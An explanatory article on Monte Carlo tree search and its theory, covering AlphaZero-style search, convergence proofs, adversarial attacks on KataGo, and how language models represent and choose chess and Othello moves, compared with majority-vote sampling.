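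When Silver and colleagues compared two networks, they wanted the strongest possible play, so they had the program always choose the most visited move. Each comparison took 400 games, and the new network replaced the old one if it won more than 55% of them. If both players had been completely deterministic, the match would have contained only two different games, one with each network playing Black. Random rotations of the board and thread timing could still make the games differ.

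A program can remove those sources of chance too, by using one orientation, one thread and a fixed number of simulations. The resulting search is still called Monte Carlo tree search, mainly because it grew out of the random-playout methods of 2006 and kept their tree, counts and averages.

### The same network with and without search

Silver and colleagues also entered AlphaGo Zero's network in a tournament without any search. It simply played the move with the highest probability, much like a language model with greedy decoding. The programs that searched had five seconds per move:

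| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

The full program used the same network as the player without search, so its advantage of 2,130 rating points must come from search. Taken literally, that gap gives the network alone an expected score of about 1 in 200,000 against the full program, although no match could be long enough to check this.

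The network alone was still very strong. Its rating of 3,055 was only 89 points below that of the program that had beaten the European champion with a search running on 176 graphics processors, which gives it an expected score of about 37% against that program. A network can therefore play Go at a high level without comparing continuations when it chooses a move. But this network had learned by imitating the results of searches, so its strength also depended heavily on search.

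### Search as a way to improve a policy

Silver and colleagues describe MCTS as a "policy improvement operator", a procedure that takes a policy and returns a better one. The network supplies its move probabilities p, and the search turns them into visit shares π, which usually favor stronger moves. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖².

The first term compares the network's value v with z, the actual result of the game. The second is smallest when p matches π. The third keeps the network's parameters θ from growing too large, and k sets how strongly it does so. The improved network then guides the next searches, which improve on it again.

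The PUCT formula was designed by hand, and it was not obvious what kind of improvement it produces. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the visit shares approximate the policy y that maximizes

Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y).

The first term is the average value of the moves under y. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much y differs from the network's prior P, and λ sets the penalty for that difference. Since λ shrinks roughly as c/√N, the search stays close to P when it has run few simulations and relies more on its own value estimates as it runs more.

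Suppose the network gives one move a prior of 80% and another 20%, but the first has a value of 0 and the second 0.5. If those values stay fixed, c = 1 and λ is exactly 1/√N, the best policy changes like this:

| Simulations | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 55% | 45% |
| 16 | 35% | 65% |
| 100 | 15% | 85% |
| 1,600 | 4% | 96% |

Frankston and Howard explain the result intuitively. If you ignore the added 1 in the formula, every move has the same PUCT score at the target probabilities. Selection always visits the move with the highest score, which shrinks that move's bonus, so the scores move closer together over time. The search approaches the target probabilities one visit at a time, without drawing moves from them.

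Grill and colleagues tested drawing moves at random in MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. They calculated the target policy exactly and used it for training, for the final move and for selection inside the tree, where the program sampled moves from it. On the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, the new version did much better than the original with 5 simulations per move, mainly because it had a better policy to train on. With 50 simulations the two were close, and most of the remaining gain came from the change to selection. That change both replaced the approximate target with the exact one and added random draws, so the experiment can't show that randomness itself helped.

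Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, kept a similar target but removed the random draws below the root, because these draws add unwanted variance to the value estimates. Their rule instead chooses the move whose share of the visits is furthest below its target.

### When there are fewer simulations than moves

Danihelka and colleagues kept random numbers at the root for more than variety. Without them, searching can make the policy worse. Suppose there are three moves, with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0, 0 and 1, and the program can run only two simulations. If it examines the two most probable moves and plays the better one, it always gets 0, whereas drawing a move straight from the network would get 0.2 on average.

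Their program, Gumbel AlphaZero, chooses at random which moves to examine. It adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each move's logit and takes the moves with the highest totals, which is equivalent to drawing moves from the policy without repeats. It then adds to each of these moves' totals a term that increases with the move's value, and plays the move with the highest new total. In the example, the two draws include the good move about 49% of the time, and the program almost always plays it when they do. Danihelka and colleagues proved that, if the values are correct, this procedure is on average at least as good as the network's own policy, even with two simulations. If the random numbers were set to zero, the original failure would return unless there were enough simulations to examine every move.

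Gumbel AlphaZero also divides the simulations at the root differently, using a method called Sequential Halving. UCT and PUCT come from the slot-machine problem, where every bad pull costs money. In a search, simulating a bad move only uses computing time, and only the move the program finally plays matters. *ε-Good Action Identification in Fixed-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) likewise evaluates a search only by its final recommendation. With 200 simulations and 16 candidate moves, Sequential Halving runs about 50 simulations in each of four rounds, divides them equally among the remaining moves and drops the worse half after each round. The program plays the last remaining move, with no temperature. Gumbel AlphaZero matched the best earlier results in Go and chess and did much better than its predecessors when simulations were few.

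Small searches matter most in training, where a program has to run millions of them. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained AlphaZero on 9 by 9 Go with 2 to 64 simulations per move, keeping the total number of simulator evaluations fixed. About 8 simulations per move worked best. Larger searches gave better moves to learn from but allowed fewer updates to the network. The paper's own training method, KLENT, did considerably better with the same number of evaluations.

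*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) changes how much weight Gumbel AlphaZero gives its search results. The original program sets a single weight for the whole position, based on the visit count of the most visited move. The new version sets a separate weight for each move, so that a value based on two visits changes the policy less than the same value based on fifty. On 9 by 9 Go, this raised the average rating over five training runs by about 108 Elo points. The lead grew to 277 points when the network also predicted a value for each move, an addition that made the original program weaker.

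Frankston and Howard use random numbers to make the search faster. In AlphaZero, each simulation depends on the counts left by the previous one, so when a program searches a single position, the graphics processor is idle much of the time. Their method, RMCTS, divides the simulations among the moves in advance according to the network's priors, so it can evaluate all the positions at the same depth together. It uses one random number per position to round each move's share to a whole number of simulations. Without the random number, two simulations divided among ten equally likely moves would always go to the same two moves. In Othello, a search with 1,024 simulations took 8.9 milliseconds instead of 390. The tree no longer adapts to what the search finds, which makes each simulation less useful, but RMCTS trained networks of the same quality in about a third of the time.

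## Does Monte Carlo tree search guarantee good play?

The probability that UCT picks a wrong move provably falls to zero as the search runs longer. Later researchers found a gap in the original proof and repaired it. Others showed that making this probability small can take longer than any computer could run.

### The convergence theorem

Kocsis and Szepesvári stated the theorem for a Markov decision process, a model in which a single player chooses actions, moves from state to state and collects rewards, possibly with some chance involved. The process must end within a fixed number of steps, D, and every reward must lie between 0 and 1. Because the rewards along a path can add up to D, they also multiply UCT's exploration bonus by D. As the number of simulations n grows, the average result at the root approaches the value of perfect play, with a bias of order (log n)/n. The probability of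 choosing a wrong move at the root tends to zero at a polynomial rate, meaning at least as fast as a constant times 1/nᵃ for some positive number a.

The proof is by induction on the depth of the tree. A tree one level deep is a slot-machine problem, which the theory of UCB1 already covers. If the averages in a tree of depth D − 1 settle quickly enough, they can serve as the payouts of the machines one level higher, and the same argument repeats up to the root. In two-player games, the opponent's moves follow the same rule with the signs reversed.

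A polynomial bound can still shrink very slowly. In Kocsis and Szepesvári's bound, the exponent a is (ρ/2)(Δ/36)², where Δ is the gap in value between the best move and the next best, and ρ is an unspecified positive constant. If ρ is 1 and Δ is 0.1, then a is about 0.000004, and halving the bound takes 2^259,200 times as many simulations. Actual searches can converge far faster than this upper bound, but evidence that they do has to come from experiments.

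Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random game trees. Each move had a hidden number, positive for one player and negative for the other, and the sign of the total decided the winner, much as the whole board decides a game of Go. Some trees had two moves per position and a depth of 20, and others had eight moves and a depth of 8. Each result is an average over 200 runs on each of 200 trees. UCT matched alpha-beta in finding the correct move, and could be faster if a small error rate was acceptable. With B moves per position and a depth of D, the number of simulations it needed grew roughly as B^(D/2), which is also how alpha-beta's work grows when the best move always comes first. However, the trees were small. The program also used a bonus that shrank faster deeper in the tree, so the experiment did not test exactly the rule in the theorem.

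### The gap in the proof

The usual analysis of UCB1 assumes that each slot machine's payouts are independent and come from a distribution that never changes. Under these assumptions, large errors in the average are exponentially rare, and a bonus that grows with the logarithm of the number of plays is enough to account for them. Only the lowest level of a search tree meets these assumptions. Higher up, a move's results depend on which replies the search tries below it, and the search chooses those replies based on earlier results.

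Kocsis and Szepesvári knew that the averages would drift and tried to account for it. But as Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) explain in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, the full version of Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof relies on a lemma that needs a kind of independence the results don't have. The problem is hard to fix because earlier work had shown that, even on slot machines with fixed odds, the total losses of a player using UCB deviate from their expected value more often than the proof allows. The probability of a large deviation falls only polynomially, so the logarithmic bonus may be too small for the errors passed up from lower in the tree.

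Shah and colleagues repaired the argument by using a larger bonus. If t is the number of visits to a position and s the number of visits to a move, the bonus is proportional to t^(1/4)/s^(1/2) instead of √(ln t / s). Here is how the two compare for a move with 100 visits, leaving out the constants, along with the form that AlphaGo Zero used:

| Visits to the position | UCT: √(ln t / s) | Repaired: t^(1/4)/s^(1/2) | AlphaGo Zero: t^(1/2)/s |
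|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.37 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.43 | 10 | 100 |

Shah and colleagues proved that, with the new bonus, the error at the root is at most δε₀ + O(n^(−1/2)). Here ε₀ is the error of the value function at the bottom of the tree, and δ is a number below 1 that depends on the tree's depth. Search therefore improves on the value function it starts with. They call AlphaGo Zero's bonus "qualitatively similar" to theirs, but their proof does not cover it.

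The gap does not show that UCT settles on wrong moves. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) had already noticed that the averages in the tree break the assumptions behind the bonus, but they also pointed out that UCT never stops trying any move entirely, so it must eventually reach the right answer.

Shah and colleagues assumed that an action always leads to the same next state. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to actions with chance outcomes, as long as the probabilities stay fixed. In its illustration on FrozenLake, a small grid on which the player may slip in an unintended direction, the error shrank and varied less between runs as the number of simulations rose. But to set the constants in the bonus, a programmer needs an estimate of the gap between the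 best and second-best actions, which is part of what the search is meant to find.

Other extensions change how the search averages results. In *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026) replaced the average cost with (1/β) ln E[exp(βz)], where z is the total cost and a higher β gives more weight to bad outcomes. The search still converges, but the basic error bound contains the factor exp(2βR), where R is the largest possible cost. With R = 1, raising β from 1 to 3 makes that factor 55 times larger, and offsetting the increase takes about 3,000 times as many simulations. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) gives a convergence result for power means, a family of averages that runs from the ordinary mean to the maximum. Coulom developed a similar method, the mixed backup in Crazy Stone, by trial and error.

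### How long "eventually" can be

Coquelin and Munos designed a tree, now known as the D-chain, that misleads UCT for as long as possible. It has only one player, who makes up to D decisions between stopping and continuing. With D = 20, the rewards are:

```
decision 1 ─ continue ─ decision 2 ─ continue ─ ... ─ decision 20 ─ continue ─ 1.00
    │                       │                             │
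  stop: 0.95              stop: 0.90                    stop: 0.00
```

The best plan is to continue 20 times. But stopping at once gives a reward of 0.95, and each further step lowers the reward for stopping by 0.05, so every reward the search finds along the way makes continuing look like a mistake.

Orseau and Munos worked out how long AlphaZero's selection rule takes to find the final reward. Suppose the policy gives both moves the same probability. The PUCT score of a move is then its average plus c√N/(1 + n), where N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c now includes the probability of ½. Let m_d be the number of simulations that have continued at least d times, so m₀ is the total. Consider the moment just before the first simulation that continues all 20 times.

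For that simulation to happen, continuing must have the higher score at every decision. At decision d, stopping has an average of exactly 1 − d/D. Continuing has an average of at most 1 − (d + 1)/D, because no simulation has reached the final reward yet. The bonus for continuing must make up the difference of at least 1/D:

c√m_(d−1) / (m_d + 1) ≥ 1/D, and therefore m_(d−1) ≥ (m_d / cD)².

Continuing also needs a bonus at least as large as that for stopping, so it can't have had more visits. The number of visits therefore at least doubles with each step back toward the start, which gives m_d ≥ 2^(D−d). With D = 20 and c = 2, at least 4,096 simulations must have continued eight times. From there, each step back divides the number by 40 and squares it:

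| Times continued | Minimum number of simulations |
|---|---|
| 8 | 4,096 |
| 7 | 10,486 |
| 6 | 68,719 |
| 5 | 2.95 million |
| 4 | 5.4 billion |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ |

Orseau and Munos simplify this to a somewhat weaker lower bound of 2^(2^k) simulations, where k is D − 1 − 2 log₂(cD), rounded down. In this example k is 8, so the search needs at least 2^256 simulations, or about 10⁷⁷. (The paper gives 2^2048, which does not follow from its own formula.) A program that examined every leaf of a complete binary tree of depth 20 would need about 2^20 evaluations, or roughly a million.

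The bound depends on several assumptions. The search would be shorter if the policy network favored continuing or the value network recognized the reward ahead. The proof also assumes that ties are broken in favor of stopping and that the search can return to branches it has already finished. If each "stop" ended the game and the program never visited the same ending twice, it would find the reward within a few dozen simulations. Orseau and Munos point out this exception and suggest avoiding it by using an infinite tree without endings.

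Changing the bonus doesn't remove the problem. For UCT's logarithmic bonus, the bound is a tower of exponentials that gets taller as the tree gets deeper. Orseau and Munos also analyze t^(1/4)/s^(1/2), the same form as in the repaired theorem, and their formula again gives 2^256 at depth 30. Coquelin and Munos found a safe version of UCT, with a bonus that grows exponentially with the remaining depth. Its worst case is far better, but it tries both moves at the root almost equally often for a very long time, even if one leads only to zeros and the other only to ones.

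The D-chain is an artificial tree, and a search that fails on it still scores 0.95 out of 1. Domshlak and Feldman (2013), in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, consider the result mostly of theoretical interest, because UCT's estimates improve from the first simulations on. They mainly object that UCT's rule limits losses during the search, even though only the final move matters. As a result, the choice of that move improves only at a polynomial rate. Their own algorithm, BRUE, achieves an exponential rate by using separate parts of each simulation for exploring and estimating. They also doubt that UCT's formula explains the success of the programs that used it. MoGo, for example, played best without the exploration bonus, on which the convergence proof depends.

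### Traps in chess

Misleading positions also occur in real games. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) studies traps, which are moves that allow the opponent to force a quick win. In a level-k trap, the opponent can force a win within k half-moves, so a minimax search of depth k + 1 is certain to find it. Among positions taken from 200 grandmaster games after 47 half-moves, about 12% contained a trap of level 5 or less.

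They then gave UCT as many positions to search as minimax would need to detect the trap. The table shows UCT's estimates for one position of each kind, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The correct value of the trap move is −1 in each position.

| Trap level | UCT's best move | Trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
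| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the trap move lower each time, but at levels 5 and 7 the difference was tiny. Ramanujan and colleagues also started the search from the position after the trap move, so that every simulation went through it. UCT soon rated the level-3 position as lost. At levels 5 and 7, its estimate usually stayed above −0.15 even after ten times as much work as minimax needed. With the level-7 trap, nearly 95% of its simulations went deeper than seven half-moves, past the depth of the win.

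Traps like these are rare in Go, where the result depends on territory across the whole board and a game seldom ends abruptly. In chess, one threat to the king can decide the game. This difference helps explain why UCT did well in Go while chess programs stayed with alpha-beta.

A poor value function only partly explains UCT's weakness in chess. In a follow-up paper, *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012) replaced UCT's random playouts with GNU Chess's evaluation function. This made UCT much stronger, but with 50,000 simulations per move it was still only about as good as a minimax search two half-moves deep with the same evaluation. When neither program had chess knowledge, UCT scored between 74% and 96% against minimax searches that used random playouts. Chess also has milder traps, in which a player loses material instead of the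 game. The researchers found at least one in 52% of the 50 grandmaster games they analyzed.

AlphaZero later played superhuman chess with MCTS, so the method can work in games with traps. Its networks had learned to recognize many dangers and steer the search toward them. That strength depends on how well the networks were trained, which the convergence theorem does not cover.

### Proving a win

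An average can't record that a position is certainly lost, because a forced loss found by the search is averaged with thousands of playouts that missed it. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search Solver* (Winands, Björnsson and Saito) fixed this by adding values for a proven win and a proven loss. A position is a proven win if at least one move leads to a proven win, and a proven loss only if every move leads to a proven loss. If only some of the moves are proven to lose, the search backs up an ordinary loss and continues.

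In the four-counter Nim game, if First opens by taking one counter, First can win against either of Second's replies. Once the program has found both wins, it marks Second's position as lost and First's opening move as winning. The search then stops, because further playouts could not change the answer.

Winands and colleagues tested the solver on Lines of Action, a board game in which a player wins by joining all their pieces into one group. In one position, plain MCTS searched for five seconds and chose a capture that won 67.2% of its simulations but lost by force in eight half-moves. The correct move forced a win in seven half-moves but won only 48.2% of its simulations. Plain MCTS found it when given a minute. The solver and alpha-beta both proved the win in less than a second.

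Ignoring moves that are proven losses can mislead the search when it compares positions. Suppose that two of a position's three moves are proven losses and the third has an average of 0.4, while another position has moves with averages of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4. With the proven losses left out, the first position looks better (0.4 against about 0.37), even though the second has more good moves. Winands and colleagues therefore let the search keep selecting proven losses until a position had received a fair number of visits.

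In 1,000 games at five seconds per move, the solver scored 65% against plain MCTS. Against the latest version of MIA, the strongest alpha-beta program for Lines of Action at the time, it scored only 11.6%, compared with 7% for plain MCTS. *Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2023) also steers the search toward positions that look easy to prove. This method won up to 96.2% of Lines of Action games against plain UCT.

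A proven win guarantees that no opponent can avoid losing, provided the program has no bugs. But a proof needs a winning answer to every possible reply, and near the start of a game of chess or Go there are far too many replies to check. So in most positions the program still has to rely on the average results of its simulations.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is an open-source Go program that works much like AlphaZero and plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program only to beat it. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo, and during its own search it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo had. The adversary used 600 simulations per move, and KataGo's search varied:

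| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is superhuman with 4,096 simulations. Running ten million takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary's last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so they could be off by ten points or more, but it clearly won most of the games.

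The adversary plays Go badly, and human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. A likely reason search helps so little is that the same network evaluates every new position in the tree. If the network is wrong about all positions with such a ring, thousands of simulations can produce the same wrong value, and only lines that reach the capture correct it.

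Elo ratings don't reveal this vulnerability. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so no set of ratings can predict all three results. A person can also carry out the attack without a computer. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, including one in which the bot had a nine-stone head start.

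KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The original adversary stopped working almost completely, but after further training it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defenses, each time training new adversaries against the defended program. All of the programs in this table used 65,536 simulations per move:

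| Defense | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| KataGo's own training on ring positions, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 42% |
| A different kind of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

The defenses had some effect. After the nine rounds, KataGo rarely lost to the earlier adversaries, and one new adversary won 81% of games against it at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a known attack is easy, but that the defense does not work against variants that a human would find no harder to handle. They also found an attack that uses no ring and instead leads KataGo to give away two stones. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations.

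Changing the type of network did not help, so Wang and colleagues suspect the training method. A program that only plays itself may never encounter the positions it evaluates wrongly. They suggest borrowing methods from other games, such as counterfactual regret minimization, which programs have used to beat professional poker players.

### Hidden information

Poker needs such methods because the standard guarantee for MCTS breaks down when players hold hidden cards. In chess, a position has a minimax value that a program can calculate without considering any other position, and the tree passes these values upward. In poker, whether to call a bet depends on how often the opponent would make the same bet with a weak hand, so it depends on the opponent's play in situations that the caller can't tell apart from the real one. Good players must also mix their moves, since betting only with strong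 hands reveals them, whereas UCT gradually puts nearly all its visits on one move. Guessing the hidden cards and searching each deal separately doesn't solve this, because both players can see everything within each search, so bluffing can't work. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) does prove a guarantee with hidden information, again with a polynomial bonus, but for a single player facing fixed probabilities rather than an opponent who can adapt. Cömer and colleagues note that Information Set MCTS, which searches over groups of positions that a player can't distinguish, has no guarantee of converging.

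## How does a language model produce a move, and why is sampling many answers not a tree search?

Monte Carlo tree search starts from a stored position and a list of legal moves, but someone has to write the position as text before a language model can choose a move.

### From the prompt to the move

The prompt can contain either the moves played so far or a description of the board. Here is one chess position in both forms:

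```
moves:  1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. d4 h6 4.
board:  r1bqkbnr/pppp1pp1/2n4p/4p3/3PP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 0 4
```

The move list is in PGN, the usual format for recording games. The board description is in FEN, which gives the eight rows of the board from Black's side to White's, with capital letters for White's pieces, small letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. The "w" means White is to move, and "KQkq" means both players still have the right to castle on either side. The remaining symbols cover a special pawn capture and the move counts. FEN leaves out earlier positions, which matter because the game is a draw if the same position occurs three times.

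Suppose White is about to move the bishop from f1 to b5. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, write each move as a starting square and an ending square, so this one consists of two tokens, "f1" and "b5". The probability of the move is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(f1b5 | game so far) = P(f1 | game so far) × P(b5 | game so far, f1).

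If the model gives "f1" a probability of 0.40 and then gives "b5" a probability of 0.45, the whole move has a probability of 0.18. The decoding program draws the first token and adds it to the text before it gets any probabilities for the second. Once it has drawn "f1", the move has to be made with the bishop on that square. The model can no longer capture a pawn with d4e5, even if that move was more likely overall, with 0.35 for "d4" and 0.80 for "e5", or 0.28 together.

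Toshniwal and colleagues tested what a model had learned about the board by stopping after the first of the two tokens and looking at its prediction for the second. After "f1", only e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6 are legal. If the model's most likely next token is "g1", it is not treating the piece as a bishop, since bishops can't move sideways. If it is "g2", the model has not accounted for White's own pawn on that square.

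Other models divide moves differently. The model in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) has a single token for each of 1,968 possible moves, so it chooses a whole move at once. General language models have tokenizers made for ordinary text, which can make chess harder to learn. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, Junkin and Nathanson (2025) found that two such models failed to learn chess with their usual tokenizers, which merged neighboring symbols such as "pk" (a pawn next to a king) into one token. Training worked once every piece and every empty square had its own token.

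### Likely moves and winning moves

Basic training penalizes a language model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose 62% of the players who reach a position make a natural-looking capture that loses. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives that capture a probability of 0.62, because the loser's moves count as much as the winner's. A search program evaluates the capture by what can happen after it.

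In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a 50-million-parameter model to predict the next character in the records of 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The model won 69.6% of its games against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish, but only 16.7% when each game began with 20 random moves. Karvonen then compared the network's *activations*, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, in games by strong and weak players. Adding the difference to the activations during play raised the win rate to 43.2% after random openings, but only to 72.3% from the normal starting position. The model could evidently play better after a random opening than it did without this change. A likely explanation is that the model was imitating its training games, where weak moves usually follow weak moves, so it predicted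 more weak moves after a random opening.

Networks can also learn to predict results directly. Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks on chess positions labeled by Stockfish. One that learned to imitate Stockfish's preferred move solved 65.7% of puzzles, while one that learned to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances for every legal move solved 83.3%. Much of the difference probably comes from the amount of data, since labeling every move gives almost 30 times as many examples. Later stages of a chatbot's training can also reward correct answers instead of likely text.

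### Looking for a board inside the network

A rules engine stores the board and updates it after every move. A language model has no board outside the text, so when it is given a move list, the network has to work out where the pieces are. To save time, the software may keep its calculations for earlier tokens, but those also come only from the text.

This extra work may make a model play a good deal worse. Junkin and Nathanson trained two networks of the same size, one on move lists and one on board descriptions. The move-list network chose Stockfish's top move about 40% of the time, compared with just over 60% for the board-description network. A larger language model trained on board descriptions was about 500 Elo points stronger than the move-list network. The training games also differed, and each result comes from a single training run, so this isn't a clean comparison.

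The best-known test of whether a model reconstructs the board used Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8 by 8 board and flip enemy discs trapped between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the model never saw the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. Memorization can't explain this, because another version did nearly as well even though its training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

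Li and colleagues then trained a *probe*, a small separate network that uses Othello-GPT's activations to predict whether each square is black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong on about 1.7% of squares. The error was about 26% on a copy of Othello-GPT with random parameters.

A probe can show that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output for one disc changed to the other color, while leaving the list of moves unchanged. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

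Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that Othello-GPT represents discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe, which uses only weighted sums of the activations, got 99.6% of squares right. A linear probe had reached only about 75% with black and white labels. They could flip or erase a disc in the model's representation of the board by adding one vector at each layer.

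Karvonen ran similar tests on the chess model, which had learned from real games instead of random ones. A linear probe identified the contents of 99.6% of squares. Karvonen then deleted a piece that the model was about to move from its internal board by subtracting a vector from the activations, without changing the text. Over 5,000 positions, the share of the model's moves that were legal on the board without that piece rose from 40.5% to 92%. Before the edit, the model had mostly moved the piece in question. The edit also blurred the positions of some other pieces, which may explain some of the 8% of moves that were still illegal.

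These experiments are good evidence that training on move lists can produce an internal board and that this board affects the moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that seven different language models trained on Othello learned similar board features.

However, Othello-GPT does not always need a complete internal board to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it sometimes arrived at them before the layer where its board was complete. Simpler cues may be enough by then, since most empty squares near the end are legal. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained Othello models further to output the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of moves, so the models may have kept only what they needed to predict the next move.

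In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models and found that in most of them, the board recovered by a probe had little or no effect on the next move. Steering a game toward positions that the probe got wrong was a poor way to cause illegal moves. The models also often played moves that contradicted the probe's board. For an ordinary model trained on 16 million human games, about 81% of the illegal moves in this test were also illegal on that board.

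The two sets of results may be compatible. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the final layer, while the board in Karvonen's model was clearest several layers earlier. A network could use its board in the middle layers to narrow down the moves and still carry an unused copy to the final layer. The two studies also used different models and training data, so it remains unclear how much a typical chess model relies on its board.

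### A hundred samples and a hundred simulations

Running 100 simulations in a tree search and asking a language model for a move 100 times both produce a count for each move. In the tree search, each simulation returns a value that changes the scores and so helps decide where the next simulation goes. The language model's earlier answers don't affect later ones if the program sends the same prompt each time, so the hundredth answer comes from the same probabilities as the first.

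Take the position with the tempting capture. The policy gives the capture a probability of 0.62, a winning quiet move 0.08, and each of six other moves 0.05. Now use the same policy in a search with PUCT and an exploration constant of 1.5. Untried moves have a value of 0. Before the first simulation all the scores are zero, so suppose the program starts with the likeliest move, the capture. The simulation returns −0.4, and the scores become:

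- **Capture:** −0.4 + 1.5 × 0.62 × √1 / 2 = 0.065
- **Quiet move:** 0 + 1.5 × 0.08 × √1 / 1 = 0.12
- **Each other move:** 0 + 1.5 × 0.05 × √1 / 1 = 0.075

The second simulation therefore tries the quiet move. Sampling would need 12.5 draws on average to produce it once. If the quiet move returns +0.5, the search stays with it until the sixth simulation, when the capture's growing bonus earns it another visit. If the capture and the quiet move keep returning the same values and the other moves return 0, the totals are:

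| Move | Probability | Expected count in 100 samples | Visits in 100 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing capture | 0.62 | 62 | 10 |
| Winning quiet move | 0.08 | 8 | 84 |
| Six other moves together | 0.30 | 30 | 6 |

The samples reproduce the model's preferences. The search can reverse them only because it uses the values −0.4 and +0.5, which the samples don't contain. If the value function had wrongly returned +0.4 for the capture, the search would have spent much longer on it, as KataGo did with its rings of stones.

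To add results to the samples, one could have the model write out the rest of the game 100 times, playing both sides, and count the wins. This would resemble Brügmann's random games, but with more realistic players. It would have the same weakness, because if the refutation of the capture is an unusual move, most of the sampled games will not include it.

### When a majority vote helps

A common way to combine samples is *self-consistency*, which returns the answer that occurs most often. In the example, this makes the wrong move more certain:

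| Samples | Chance that the capture gets over half the votes | Chance that the quiet move appears at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 8% |
| 11 | 80% | 60% |
| 101 | 99% | 99.98% |

With 101 samples, the right move will almost certainly appear at least once but will almost certainly lose the vote. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove the general result in *When More Sampling Hurts*: as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* shows that the number of samples needed for this grows roughly as 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference in probability between the top two answers.

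In that 2025 paper's terms, the capture's lead of 0.54 is very large, so a handful of samples usually settles the vote, whereas a lead of 0.02 would require thousands.

Voting often helps. Bay and Yearick analyzed 256 samples from a small Llama model on each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single sample was correct about 27% of the time, and the vote was correct 45% of the time. The correct answer had a majority on only 20% of the problems. On the others that the vote got right, the wrong answers were scattered enough for the correct one to win without a majority. But the vote stopped improving after about 64 samples, even though 88% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 256. Voting also discards correct answers from stronger models. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that when GPT-4.1 mini made nine attempts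 at each problem, a wrong answer outvoted the correct one on 6.6% of the problems.

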